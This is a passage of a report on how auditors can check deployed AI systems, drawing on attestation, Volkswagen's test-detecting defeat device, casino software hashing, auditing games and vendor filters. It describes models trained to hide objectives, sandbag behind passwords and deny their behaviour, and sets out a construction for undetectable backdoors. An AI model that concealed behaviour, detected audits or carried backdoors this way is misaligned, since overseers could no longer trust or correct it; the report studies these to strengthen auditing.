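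Attestation also shows which program is running, but not that the program is sound. For example, Amir (2026) reports in *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability* that a researcher earned $150,000 for finding a flaw in Private Cloud Compute that let an attacker write files with the highest privileges.

The signed statement is only as trustworthy as the hardware that produces it, and checking that hardware still depends on people inspecting equipment and paperwork. Apple photographs the components of each server at high resolution before sealing it, and an outside observer monitors the checks made when the server arrives at the data centre. Apple's *SOC 3* (2026) reports a conventional audit, in which Ernst & Young examined management's claims about its controls over setting up these servers from May 2025 to April 2026.

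In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, with chips from NVIDIA and Intel. For components that could leak user data if compromised, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes attestation that starts from at least two pieces of hardware made by independent vendors. One chipmaker's dishonesty or carelessness would not be enough to let someone fake the result. Apple also keeps a tamper-evident ledger of all the Google hardware it uses for the system. When it announced the expansion, Apple was still phasing in the full set of protections over the summer.

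Apple's Private Cloud Compute deletes the user's data once it has sent the reply, and it has no general-purpose logging. Apple designed it this way to protect privacy, but this is the most awkward feature for the tenant's auditor. If the benefits chatbot ran on such a system, the auditor could be very confident about which program had handled the tenant's message and still have no idea what text had reached the model. Attestation therefore can't replace a record of the request. The measurement also has to cover the data that the rules depend on. If the income limit sits in a data file that the server loads after the measurement, the measurement is the same for an old limit and a new one.

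### Differential testing, and how Volkswagen beat the test

An auditor can also use differential testing, which means building a separate copy from the reviewed source and rules, sending the same inputs to the copy and the live system, and looking for differences in behaviour. If compiled code decides eligibility, one case that the copy approves and the live system refuses proves that something differs, perhaps the program, the data or the settings. If a model decides, a single difference means little, and the auditor has to compare how often each system refuses over many runs.

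The method doesn't require special hardware or a readable copy of the live program. But it covers only the inputs the auditor tries, and it fails if the live system can detect the test.

Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised when they were undergoing an emissions test. Regulators ran the test in a laboratory, with the car on rollers following a published pattern of speeds. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of using a defeat device, a mechanism that weakens emission controls in normal driving. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides.

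The details became public largely through *How They Did It* (2017), in which Contag, Li and colleagues analyzed the software built into the engine's control computer. Bosch made the computer and wrote its code, which carmakers adjusted for each model by setting constants. The researchers found no evidence that carmakers had written any of the code, and strong evidence that Bosch had created the defeat device and Volkswagen had enabled it.

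The device worked by ruling out official tests. If temperatures and air pressure were within certain ranges when the engine started, the software kept the emission controls in their clean setting in case a test was under way. It then tracked how far the car had travelled over time and compared this with pairs of curves. Each pair marked the most and the least distance a car could have covered by each moment in a particular official test, with some tolerance. Once the car had gone outside every pair, the software treated the drive as a real journey and switched to the dirtier setting. Some firmware from December 2014, when California's regulator was already investigating, also checked whether the driver had turned the steering wheel by more than 20 degrees, for some of the curves.

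Reading the documentation would not have helped much, because Bosch's function sheets showed the logic in a diagram on page 3102 of 8771 and labelled the result "customer-specific acoustic condition". Contag and colleagues got these sheets from websites for car-tuning enthusiasts and couldn't be completely sure they were genuine, so they checked that the key parts matched the firmware code.

They then wrote a program to search other firmware for the same trick. It looked for code that read two curves at the same point in time and tested whether the distance lay between them. It also compared the curves with the official test patterns. The program completed its analysis of 924 of the 963 firmware files and found the device in 406. It took less than two minutes per file on average, which the researchers estimated was over a hundred times faster than testing a car on rollers.

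Only 333 of those 406 files had at least one working curve. In the other 73, the constants had disabled every curve. An auditor with Bosch's code but without each carmaker's constants couldn't have told the two groups apart. The same applies to an AI product in which one company writes the software and another supplies the settings, which is a strong reason to ask for both.

The search program could find only devices based on driving curves, so the researchers found the Fiat 500X's timer by hand. Because emission tests are fairly short, a car can limit its emissions for that long and then stop. An AI product could detect an audit from equally crude clues, such as the auditor's account number or a burst of nearly identical questions. Differential tests are more convincing if the auditor sends them through ordinary accounts at an ordinary pace, and more convincing still if the auditor has also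 seen the code.

### How gambling regulators check a slot machine

Gambling regulators routinely make this comparison. A modern slot machine is a computer, its owner could profit from altering it, and the player can't see inside. So a laboratory or regulator examines the software before approval and records its hash, and inspectors later check that the installed software has the same hash. For instance, when casinos in Washington State receive new software, regulators can compare it with the approved version using a free tool described in the Washington State Gambling Commission's *EagleCheck and manufacturer signature list downloads*.

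Nevada has some of the most detailed rules. Under the Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Technical Standards for Gaming Devices and Associated Equipment* (2026), a gaming machine must check its programs and data against the approved copies whenever someone turns it on, resets the game or opens the door. If the check fails, nobody can play until an operator steps in. A system that runs games from a central server must check the server's programs at least every 24 hours and whenever an inspector asks, and must keep the results for 90 days. The server must also log every change to those programs, with the date, the person and the reason. Full administrator access requires at least two people.

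The rules have to define which software must be checked. The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Regulation 14* (2026) includes anything that affects whether a player wins, in both source and compiled form, along with the software that does the checking. It excludes artwork and sound unless players need them to understand the game. This distinction would be harder to make for a chatbot, where "be warm and encouraging" is in the same prompt as the income limit and may change how the model applies that limit.

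Inspectors used to switch a gaming machine off, take out the storage and test it in a separate device. Many now plug in a laptop and have the machine compute its own hashes. Toms (2023), writing in *GAT* for the testing company Gaming Laboratories International, explains this method. It is much quicker, and an inspector can check a whole row of machines at once. Toms acknowledges that a hacker could program a machine to return the right hashes, but replies that a laboratory has already verified the software before installation. This is a weak answer, because a hacker could tamper with the machine later. Toms's better answer is that inspectors can still remove the software and test it externally. The company sells tools for both methods, but Toms calls the newer one a complement to the old, not a replacement.

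Nevada requires machines to support a keyed hash as well as a plain one. If the inspector chooses a new key each time, a rigged machine can't return a stored hash, although it could still pass the check by hashing a clean copy of the approved software. Washington records SHA-1 and MD5 hashes, and Nevada's on-demand check uses SHA-1, but researchers have constructed pairs of different files with the same hash under each function. A dishonest manufacturer could in principle prepare such a pair, submit the harmless file for approval and install the other. An AI auditor should ask for a stronger function such as SHA-256.

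Britain also requires a check on results. The Gambling Commission's *Testing strategy for compliance with remote gambling and software technical standards* (2021) requires an approved laboratory to examine an online game's mathematics and source code, and to play the game, before release. The laboratory's report must identify the exact version by its software number and digital signature. Once the game is live, the company must compare its actual payouts with the advertised rate. The payouts might reveal an error that the laboratory missed, whereas a hash would not, because the approved and installed programs would both contain it.

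These checks still require trust in the inspectors. In 1998, the Las Vegas Sun's *Slot cheater receives seven year prison term* reported that Ronald Harris, a former agent of Nevada's Gaming Control Board, led a ring that won rigged jackpots in Las Vegas, Reno and Lake Tahoe, and received a seven-year prison sentence.

The casino check is simple because there is an approved version to compare with, which an AI auditor usually lacks. Deployers can rewrite a prompt several times a week without asking anyone. They could still lodge the hash of each release with an outsider on the day it goes live, as Apple does with its public log, and have their servers check themselves daily. If the city had required its deployer to do this, with checks that covered the rules in memory as well as on disk, an auditor arriving in April could look up 9 March in the log and see whether the tenant's server had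 still been running February's rules.

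## Rules trained into the model: what access to its internals adds

An auditor can hash a model's weights as easily as a policy file, and a match proves that the deployer is running the model the vendor released. But nobody can read weights the way they read a policy file, so the auditor still wouldn't know what rules the model follows. If the benefits chatbot becomes evasive about eligibility whenever a message mentions violence, and no prompt, policy file or filter accounts for this, the likely source is the model's training.

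### How a written policy turns into numbers

Suppose the vendor's staff decide that the model should never promise anyone money. They write or generate thousands of conversations in which an assistant follows this policy, and train the model on them. For each example, the training software measures how badly the model predicted the assistant's words, a quantity called the loss. It then replaces each weight *w* with

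*w* − *η* × ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *L* is the loss, *η* is a small step size, and the gradient ∂*L*/∂*w* is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. After many rounds the model tends to follow the policy, which exists only as small changes spread across a huge number of weights. Those weights also affect everything else the model does.

The vendor may still have the policy document and the training examples, and an auditor should ask for both. They show what the vendor meant to teach, but the model may have learned something else. For example, a model trained never to promise money may have learned to tell eligible tenants that they don't qualify.

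Researchers can plant such rules deliberately. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour was to give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback, and another was to subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers trained half the versions on conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and the other half on documents about invented tests in which the model had shown it. The system prompt contained only a made-up model name and company, so an auditor who read it would have learned nothing about the behaviour. Asking the model would not have revealed much more, because the researchers had also trained it not to confess.

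### What each kind of access allows

The argument that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit comes mainly from Casper and colleagues, who reviewed the techniques that each further kind of access makes possible. The right-hand column applies these techniques to the tenant's case.

| Access | What the auditor can do | In the tenant's case |
|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities | See how close the model came to a different answer | Find out whether "not eligible" won by 51% to 49% or by 99% to 1% |
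| Activations, the numbers a model computes while handling a request | Train a probe, a small classifier that looks for a concept in them | Check whether the model registered that the partner had left |
| Weights and gradients | Compute which changes to an input would most alter the output | Search for wordings that flip the decision |
| Fine-tuning, which is further training | Bring out abilities that prompting does not | Train on a few correct decisions and see whether the errors stop |
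| Training data | Search for the examples that taught a behaviour | Look for conversations in which an assistant avoids confirming eligibility |

Casper and colleagues point out that queries can prove that a failure exists, but a finite number of them can't, without further assumptions, prove that there are none. Access to the model's internals can provide evidence that a failure is absent. Their example is a model that might pander to users' politics. A black-box auditor could only look for pandering in the model's answers, while a white-box auditor could test whether a classifier can tell from the model's activations if the user has said they are conservative or liberal. If it can't, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to the user's politics. This evidence is imperfect because a better classifier might succeed.

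Internal access also makes searching for failures more efficient. Attackers used open models, where they could use gradients, to develop several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2. The same text then worked on the closed models. Access to training data can also expose harmful content. Researchers who searched widely used datasets found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked.

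This is a good argument that white-box access gives auditors more techniques. It doesn't establish how much better they do with those techniques, and later experiments have had mixed results.

### The search for a hidden objective

The best-known experiment is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a 2025 auditing game by Marks and colleagues at Anthropic. In an auditing game, one group plants a behaviour in a model and another group tries to find it without being told what it is. The researchers trained a model to pursue reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the system that scores its answers, and to keep this objective secret. Three of the four teams found it; the team that failed could only query the model through an interface, without access to its weights or training data.

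That result supports Casper and colleagues, but only one team played with restricted access, and it may just have been weaker or unlucky. The winning teams had both the weights and the data, so their success doesn't show which of the two mattered.

Human teams can't play again once they know the answer, but AI agents can. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that solved the same game in 13% of its attempts. The agent tended to fixate on its early guesses. The success rate rose to 42% when another program ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings. Anthropic found that tools for interpreting activations and a tool for searching the training data by meaning were both key to winning. These results call for some caution because Anthropic developed the agent on the same game it used to test it.

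The AuditBench experiments were broader and showed less benefit from white-box tools. An AI investigator with an ordinary chat interface identified the planted behaviour in 35.5% of runs, with ten guesses allowed per run. The best tool raised this to 58%. It had another model write many openings of plain text, without the usual chat format, and collected the target's continuations. No white-box tool did as well. On the model versions easiest to audit, white-box tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average, but on the versions with the strongest training against confession they lowered it slightly.

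For a model with a hidden hostility to AI regulation, the investigator without extra tools succeeded in 1 of 16 runs. It succeeded in 8 of 16 with a tool that breaks activations into recognisable concepts, which here included AI governance and criticism of government. It succeeded in 15 of 16 when it could force the model to begin its answer with chosen words. In other cases, the investigator ignored or misread good evidence from the tools, or followed false leads from them. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards, so a stronger one might make better use of the same evidence.

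Sheshadri and colleagues call their best tools black-box because they don't use activations. But the tools require control over the raw text that reaches the model, which a member of the public doesn't have in a chat window. An auditor who can't get the weights should at least ask for that control and for the ability to choose the first words of the reply. The investigator also had no tool for searching the training data, so AuditBench doesn't show how much the data contributed in 2025.

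Auditors with white-box access can also fail when the other side tries hard to mislead them. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run by the UK AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic to test whether auditors could detect sandbagging, in which a model conceals how capable it is. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless but had odd habits, such as using too many double negatives, to confuse the auditors. After 160 person-hours with transcripts, prompts and activation probes, the auditors had identified one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly labelled all three harmless models as sandbaggers.

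They then got 80 more hours and permission to fine-tune, and still classified only two of the five models correctly. Training on a single correct answer restored the full ability of both sandbagging models, but it sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove sandbagging. Fine-tuning is still useful to an auditor who only needs to know what a model can do, because it can bring out hidden ability even if nobody can tell whether the model was sandbagging.

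### Trading access against data and computing power

These games compare a few fixed kinds of access. Goyal and colleagues instead varied together how much of the model's internal calculation the auditor could see, how many queries it could make, and how much compute it had, measured by the number of parameters in the small neural network it trained as a detector. At the lowest level of access, the auditor saw only the model's answer. Higher levels added the model's probabilities or raw score, then the activations of its hidden layers (the intermediate stages of its calculation), working back from the output towards the input.

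The fairness task used 1,650 small classifiers, each with five inputs, one of which said which of two groups a person belonged to. The detector had to estimate the fairness gap, which is the difference between the two groups' average predictions:

gap = | average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 0 |

With a reasonably large detector, going from 4 queries to 100 cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. Enlarging the detector cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, and seeing more of the model cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is a property of the model's outputs, so the auditor mainly needs enough of them. If an auditor counts yes and no answers, with half the queries from each group, the standard error of the gap is at most about 1/√*n*, or 0.10 with 100 queries and 0.01 with 10,000. An auditor who suspects that the benefits chatbot refuses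 single parents more often than couples should spend the budget on queries rather than on trying to get the weights.

In the manipulation task, a dishonest developer received one query but returned the model's response to another. To make the switch hard to spot, Goyal and colleagues chose the nearest input that got the opposite answer with similar confidence. They used 1,500 small classifiers and scored the detector by AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen manipulated response a higher score than a randomly chosen unmanipulated one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

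With only the yes-or-no answers, the detector stayed at about 0.5 regardless of its size or the number of queries. Adding the raw score raised this by 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer by a further 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing, and the first hidden layer by 0.05. The first layer probably helped because it is closest to the input and retains traces of the one the developer really used. With this access, more queries helped, up to about 100 per model. The access was necessary, but it brought the average to only about 0.7, which would still leave many false accusations. The auditor in this experiment saw reported activations but didn't have the weights, which would have allowed it to run the queries independently and compare the answers.

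For the lie-detection task, they used four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A system prompt told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive, and the user asked whether a statement was true. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer that it otherwise got right. The detector saw the question and the reply but not the system prompt. These are the average scores:

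| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

On average, almost all the benefit of access came from the hidden layer nearest the output, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Results differed widely between models. With the reply text alone, detectors scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral, where adding deeper layers also kept improving the score.

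The table also illustrates what Goyal and colleagues mean by an exchange rate. An auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers does nearly as well as one with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. Goyal and colleagues draw level curves through combinations of resources that give equally good audits. Where a curve slopes, an auditor and a company can bargain. For example, the company could withhold the activations but provide many more transcripts. No such trade was possible in the manipulation task, because no number of queries made up for seeing only the answers.

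They then tested the detectors on kinds of lie that were absent from the training data. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one unfamiliar kind of lie, a model under pressure chose a different answer from the one it gave in neutral conditions. On those lies, the detectors for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing. Performance on them was best with word probabilities and fell when the detector also saw hidden layers. More transcripts usually lowered it slightly too. The detectors had probably learned to recognize signs that a model had been ordered to deceive, which other lies may lack. An auditor seldom knows in advance what kind of lie to look for, so these poor results matter more than the high scores in the table.

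### How far simulated audits carry over

The exact exchange rates shouldn't go into a contract or a law. To train the fairness detector, Goyal and colleagues needed over a thousand other models whose true gaps they already knew, which no real auditor has. Their contour charts plot the best of 64 runs, and a real auditor may get only one run. On the other hand, a better method could achieve more with the same resources, so the results are a lower bound on what an auditor could do. The more reliable lesson is that the useful kind of access depends on the question.

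Auditing games have a different weakness. Researchers plant the behaviour, so the success rate depends partly on how they built the model. *How to train your model organism* (2026) tested this with models that had planted biases in medical settings. An auditing agent found racial bias most often, then gender bias, then age bias. Black-box audits succeeded more often on models that more readily put their bias into words, with a correlation of 0.79.

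Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 misread a line of code that picks a random number. In 26 of 30 attempts, it said the code gave values from 2 to 9, when the real range was 2 to 11. The mistake was caused by the misleading names of the code's two inputs, "max" and "min". When an investigating agent renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30 attempts.

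Karvonen and colleagues collected thousands of such cases and had an AI model predict whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. Three tools for reading activations, all of which had helped in earlier auditing games, didn't improve its predictions. The tools often produced descriptions of the relevant concept and the behaviour, but almost never of one causing the other. The experiment only tested reading activations, so altering them might still help.

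This experiment is the most relevant to the question the tenant's auditor is asking. To find out whether the sentence about the threat caused the wrong answer, the auditor could remove it from the full prompt and run both versions thirty times. A complete investigation of this kind cost Karvonen and colleagues about $1 to $2. It requires the exact text that reached the model and the same model version, but not the weights.

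### Backdoors that the weights do not reveal

A sufficiently skilled auditor might have found any of the behaviours in these experiments. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that a model can contain planted behaviour that no auditor with realistic computing power can find, even with all the weights. In the paper's example, a bank hires an outside company to train a model for deciding on loans. The model is accurate, but the company has built in a backdoor. With a secret key, the company can work out a slight change to any refused application that would get it approved, and could then sell approvals.

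One way to build this is with digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered model checks minor details of each application, such as the last digits of the amount, for a valid signature and changes its decision if there is one. This works with any classifier, and no efficient tester with only black-box access could find an application on which the altered and original models differ. Someone with the weights might notice the part that checks signatures, though, so this version strengthens the case for white-box access.

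Another version survives inspection of the weights. It applies to a simple kind of network that decides by the sign of a sum:

decision = sign of Σ *wᵢ* cos(2π(*gᵢ*·*x* + *bᵢ*))

Here *x* is the application as a list of numbers, each *gᵢ* is a list of random numbers that the trainer draws at the start, and each *bᵢ* is a random offset. Training sets only the weights *wᵢ*. A dishonest trainer picks a secret key *k* and draws the *gᵢ* so that every product *gᵢ*·*k* is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding *k* to an application then shifts the angle inside every cosine by about half a turn. Because cos(*θ* + π) = −cos *θ*, every term changes sign, which reverses the decision.

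The *gᵢ* look like ordinary random numbers to anyone without *k*. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient method can tell the dishonestly trained network from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing, even given access to all the weights and the training data.

The proof assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Much of the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers relies on the same assumption. The proof also requires that the auditor has limited computing power and that the trainer controls the random numbers. It concerns a network with a single hidden layer, whose random numbers stay fixed, whereas a modern language model has many layers and training normally changes nearly all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether this kind of backdoor would survive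 further training.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) later relaxed some of these conditions and extended the result to a class of deep networks. The backdoor lets its owner make very different inputs produce almost the same output, and even unlimited computing power would barely help an auditor detect it. But the first layer must still consist of fixed random numbers, and the later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. Bogdanov and colleagues add that a 2024 extension to language models depends on a cryptographic tool that is still far from practical.

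The proofs also don't cover the most commonly studied way to plant a backdoor in a language model, which is to slip bad examples into its training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) showed that if the secret trigger enters training only through the labels on the examples, an auditor with the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can reconstruct the trigger by repeating the attacker's training. Getting those examples is hard, because the weights don't supply them and the auditor may have none until after an incident.

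An undetectable backdoor is unlikely to explain the tenant's wrong answer. She sent an ordinary message, and such a backdoor has to leave the model's answers to ordinary messages unchanged, or ordinary testing would expose it. The theorems matter more when somebody who knows the key could benefit from a favourable decision. An auditor then can't honestly certify from the weights alone that the model has no backdoor.

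The auditor may be able to prevent or disable a backdoor instead of finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer supply the random numbers for training and require proof that the trainer used them. For a finished model, they suggest adding random noise to each input and averaging the answers, which counteracts a small secret change to the input but fails if the trainer planned for a larger one. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that in some settings a user can remove a backdoor without finding it, using only black-box access. Whether this is possible depends on the pattern of correct answers in the task, which a dishonest trainer doesn't control.

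## Vendor documents on built-in safety layers

A vendor can put separate software around the model it trains, and that software can prevent a deployer's rules from working without changing them. Suppose the vendor's filter deletes a sentence from the tenant's message. The deployer's rule bundle is still correct and its server still assembled the right prompt, but the model answers a different question from the one the tenant asked.

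Neumann and Singh describe such components as a hierarchy of authority, in which a higher component can cancel what a lower one does without most of the companies involved seeing it. Several components may also look like one from outside. For example, a content-moderation service may contain a model, filters on its output, queues for human review and customer-specific settings. The auditor should therefore first ask the vendor how many layers there are.

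### Rewritten prompts and switched models

The best-known early cases of hidden rewriting involved image generators. In July 2022, OpenAI announced that DALL-E 2 would draw a wider range of people when a request didn't specify race or gender, but didn't explain how. Users tried the unfinished request "a person holding a sign that says", and some of the signs read "black" or "female", which suggested that OpenAI was adding words to the end of requests.

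OpenAI disclosed much more about DALL-E 3. In its October 2023 system card, a report on the model's tests and safeguards, OpenAI explained that ChatGPT rewrote requests before they reached the image model, partly to add detail and partly to enforce policy, for example by removing the names of public figures. From November, developers building on the model received the rewritten text in a field called `revised_prompt`. They couldn't turn the rewriting off, but those who saved the field had a record of every change, which is most of what an auditor would want.

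Google was vaguer about Gemini. In February 2024, Gemini drew German soldiers of 1943 as Black and Asian people, and Google suspended its ability to generate images of people. Outsiders suspected that Gemini was adding diversity terms to users' requests. Google blamed "tuning" that had failed to allow for cases where showing a range of people made no sense. Tuning could mean further training, which an auditor would investigate through the weights and the training data, or extra instructions, which would be in the compiled instruction set. Google's explanation may well have been honest, but an auditor couldn't tell from it which of these to request.

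A vendor can also send an unchanged request to a different model. On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. Later that month, subscribers who had chosen GPT-4o complained that a different model was answering them. On 27 September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that OpenAI was testing the system and described the trigger as sensitive and emotional topics, a much broader category than acute distress. OpenAI had disclosed the routing before it began, but not the threshold for it. The switch applied to single messages, and ChatGPT would name the active model, but users had to know to ask.

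A newer layer rewrites some of the model's output. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's document, describes how Anthropic treats the visible text that Claude Fable 5 writes between tool calls. If a passage is 50 to 500 tokens long, a smaller model, Haiku 4.5, replaces it with a shorter paraphrase. Anthropic does this to make it harder for other developers to train models on Fable's output.

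That is a legitimate purpose, but the paraphrasing could mislead an auditor. If the benefits chatbot ran on Fable, a log might contain the sentence "the partner still lives there" just before the model calculated the household's income. The sentence would look like Fable's own reasoning but might be Haiku's summary of something more careful. For a few days after Fable's launch, a bug also limited the paraphrasing on one of Anthropic's services, so the auditor would need the date and the service to tell whether the words in the log were Fable's or Haiku's.

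### What the vendor should document for each layer

The table's middle column shows what a vendor might write about the filter in the tenant's case if the filter had removed the sentence about the threat.

| Entry | Example | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Keep violent threats away from the model | To judge whether deleting a victim's account was a mistake or the intended result |
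| Position | After the deployer sends the prompt, before the model reads it | The deployer's copy of the prompt still contains the sentence |
| Trigger | A classifier scores each sentence for violence | To write test messages |
| Threshold | Acts on scores above 0.7 out of 1 | To tell whether the tenant's sentence was a borderline case |
| Action | Deletes the sentence and passes on the rest | A deletion leaves no refusal for anyone to notice |
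| Error rates | Acts on 0.5% of harmless messages; misses 5% of real threats | To estimate how many other people it affected |
| Version dates | Threshold lowered from 0.8 to 0.7 on 5 March | The same message might have passed in February |
| Off switch | Vendor staff, or the deployer with the vendor's approval | To run the message with and without the filter, and to ask who had it off |
| Notice | None to the user; a code in the response to the deployer | To find out whether the deployer could have known |

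Vendors usually describe a layer's purpose, but a description of what it does to a message is more useful for explaining an incident. If a filter blocks a message, the tenant sees an error she can complain about, but if it deletes a sentence, she gets a fluent, confident and wrong answer with no error.

The auditor needs the version dates and the scale to interpret the threshold. Lowering it from 0.8 to 0.7 could immediately multiply the filter's mistakes if many ordinary sentences about violence score between those values. The auditor should also ask where the layer doesn't run, because a filter may cover only some of the vendor's services, and vendors sometimes switch safeguards off for testing, as OpenAI did in 2026.

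### How a 0.5% error rate adds up

If one million people each send one harmless request and a filter wrongly blocks 0.5% of those requests, it blocks 5,000 people. If each person sends ten harmless requests and the errors occur at random, each has a 4.9% chance (1 − 0.995^10) of being wrongly blocked at least once.

Harmful requests are usually rare, so most of what a filter blocks can be harmless even when the filter is good. Let *H* be the number of harmless requests, *M* the number of harmful ones, *f* the share of harmless requests that the filter blocks and *d* the share of harmful ones that it catches. The share of blocks that are mistakes is

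*fH* / (*fH* + *dM*)

If a filter receives one million harmless requests and 1,000 harmful ones, and blocks 0.5% of the harmless requests and 95% of the harmful ones, it blocks 5,000 harmless requests and 950 harmful ones. About 84% of the requests it blocks are therefore harmless, yet the vendor could truthfully advertise that the filter catches 95% of harmful requests and passes 99.5% of harmless ones.

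These rates are realistic. In January 2025, Anthropic reported that its constitutional classifiers, filters trained from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, had raised refusals on a sample of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. A year later, it reported a refusal rate of 0.05% for an improved version. That is about 3,800 refusals per million harmless requests for the first version and 500 for the second.

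An average can also conceal a group that the filter treats much worse than everyone else. Suppose that 1% of the harmless requests mention violence at home:

| Harmless requests | Number | Wrongly blocked | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention violence at home | 10,000 | 2,000 | 20% |
| Everything else | 990,000 | 3,000 | 0.3% |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 0.5% |

The overall rate is still 0.5%, but the tenant's risk is one in five. An auditor who tests 200 randomly chosen harmless messages should expect one wrongful block, and would probably dismiss it as chance. With 200 harmless messages about violence at home, the auditor should expect 40. The vendor should break down its error rates by subject and language. It should also describe the messages it used to measure them, because a rate measured on programmers' questions is of little use to a city's housing office.

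### What vendors publish, and what EU law requires

No common type of public document contains all nine entries. System cards come closest to describing a safety layer's purpose and sometimes include error rates, but they mostly cover a model as it was at release, and a filter can change the following week.

Published behaviour specifications, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, describe how a company wants its model to behave. They help an auditor decide whether an answer was a fault or a policy. They are poor evidence of what a filter did, because a separate filter can act before the model has read anything. An auditor also needs the version that was in force at the time of the incident, since vendors revise these documents. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #193*, noted that OpenAI had updated its Model Spec around the start of November.

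Filter documentation written for developers is much more useful. Microsoft's pages on the Azure OpenAI content filter list the categories (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm), the four severity levels and the default setting, which blocks content rated medium or above. They also explain that the deployer receives an error code if the filter blocks the prompt, or a marker in the response if it cuts off the answer. Deployers can adjust the thresholds but need Microsoft's approval to turn the filters off. The main gap is that the pages don't give error rates. Microsoft lists the languages it used for training and testing, warns that quality may vary in others, and advises deployers to run their own tests.

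The European Union's AI Act requires vendors of general-purpose AI models to inform the companies that build on them. The Act calls such a company a "downstream provider" and an organisation that uses the finished system a "deployer". In the tenant's case, the company that built the chatbot would be the downstream provider and the city would be the deployer.

Article 53 of the Act requires the vendor to keep documentation up to date and make it available to downstream providers. It has to give them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, and to contain at least the items in Annex XII. These include:

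- the tasks the model is meant for and the kinds of system it can go into
- the acceptable use policy, the release date and the licence
- how the model interacts with hardware or software outside it, and the relevant software versions
- the architecture and number of parameters
- the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs
- the technical means of integrating the model, such as instructions for use
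- the type and origin of the training data, and how the vendor selected it

The annex doesn't specifically mention safety filters, their thresholds, their error rates or who can switch them off. A deployer could argue that a filter that deletes one in five messages about domestic violence is a limitation of the model, or that the annex's item on outside software covers it. The vendor could answer that the filter is part of its service, not the model, and that Article 53 protects trade secrets. The deployer's argument seems stronger where nobody can buy the model without the filter, but the text doesn't settle the matter.

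The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and vendors of older ones have until August 2027. Vendors that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice also promise to answer downstream providers' requests for further information within 14 days, except in unusual circumstances. But Annex XII documents go to the downstream provider, not the public, so an outside auditor has to get them from the company under audit unless an authority uses its own power to demand them.

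The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives a rough idea of how much companies disclose voluntarily. Its researchers score developers from 0 to 100 on what they disclose about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. In the December 2025 edition, the average score of 13 companies was 41, down from 58 the year before, although the researchers also changed the questions. IBM scored 95, Writer 72 and AI21 Labs 66. The other ten scored below 50, including Anthropic (46), Google (41), OpenAI (35), Meta (31), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14). The scores measure whether a company discloses something, not whether it is true, but an auditor could still use them to predict which vendors will need the most questions.

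### When the vendor is wrong about its own filter

A vendor can write a careful and honest document about a safety layer that isn't running. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed in its *Risk Report* (2026) that from May 2025 to April 2026, its filters against biological weapons had not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, puts the scale at about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted these contractors.

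The cause was a flag intended only for internal use, which turned off both the blocking and the record of what the filters would have caught. Anyone who checked the records for this traffic during those eleven months would have seen no alarms, the same result as if there had been nothing to catch.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had written, and it marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate tests of the safeguards. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic found no evidence of worrying misuse in the 62. That is reassuring, though only one model did the search. But Anthropic had issued its assessment of chemical and biological risk in February, while the filters were still off, and had to downgrade it in August. An auditor who relied on the February document would have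 made the same mistake as Anthropic.

The auditor should ask which software, as well as which people, can switch off the safety filter. The auditor can ask for every flag, account type and network route that bypasses it, then test each one by sending a harmless message that should trigger the filter.

### METR's reading of the private version

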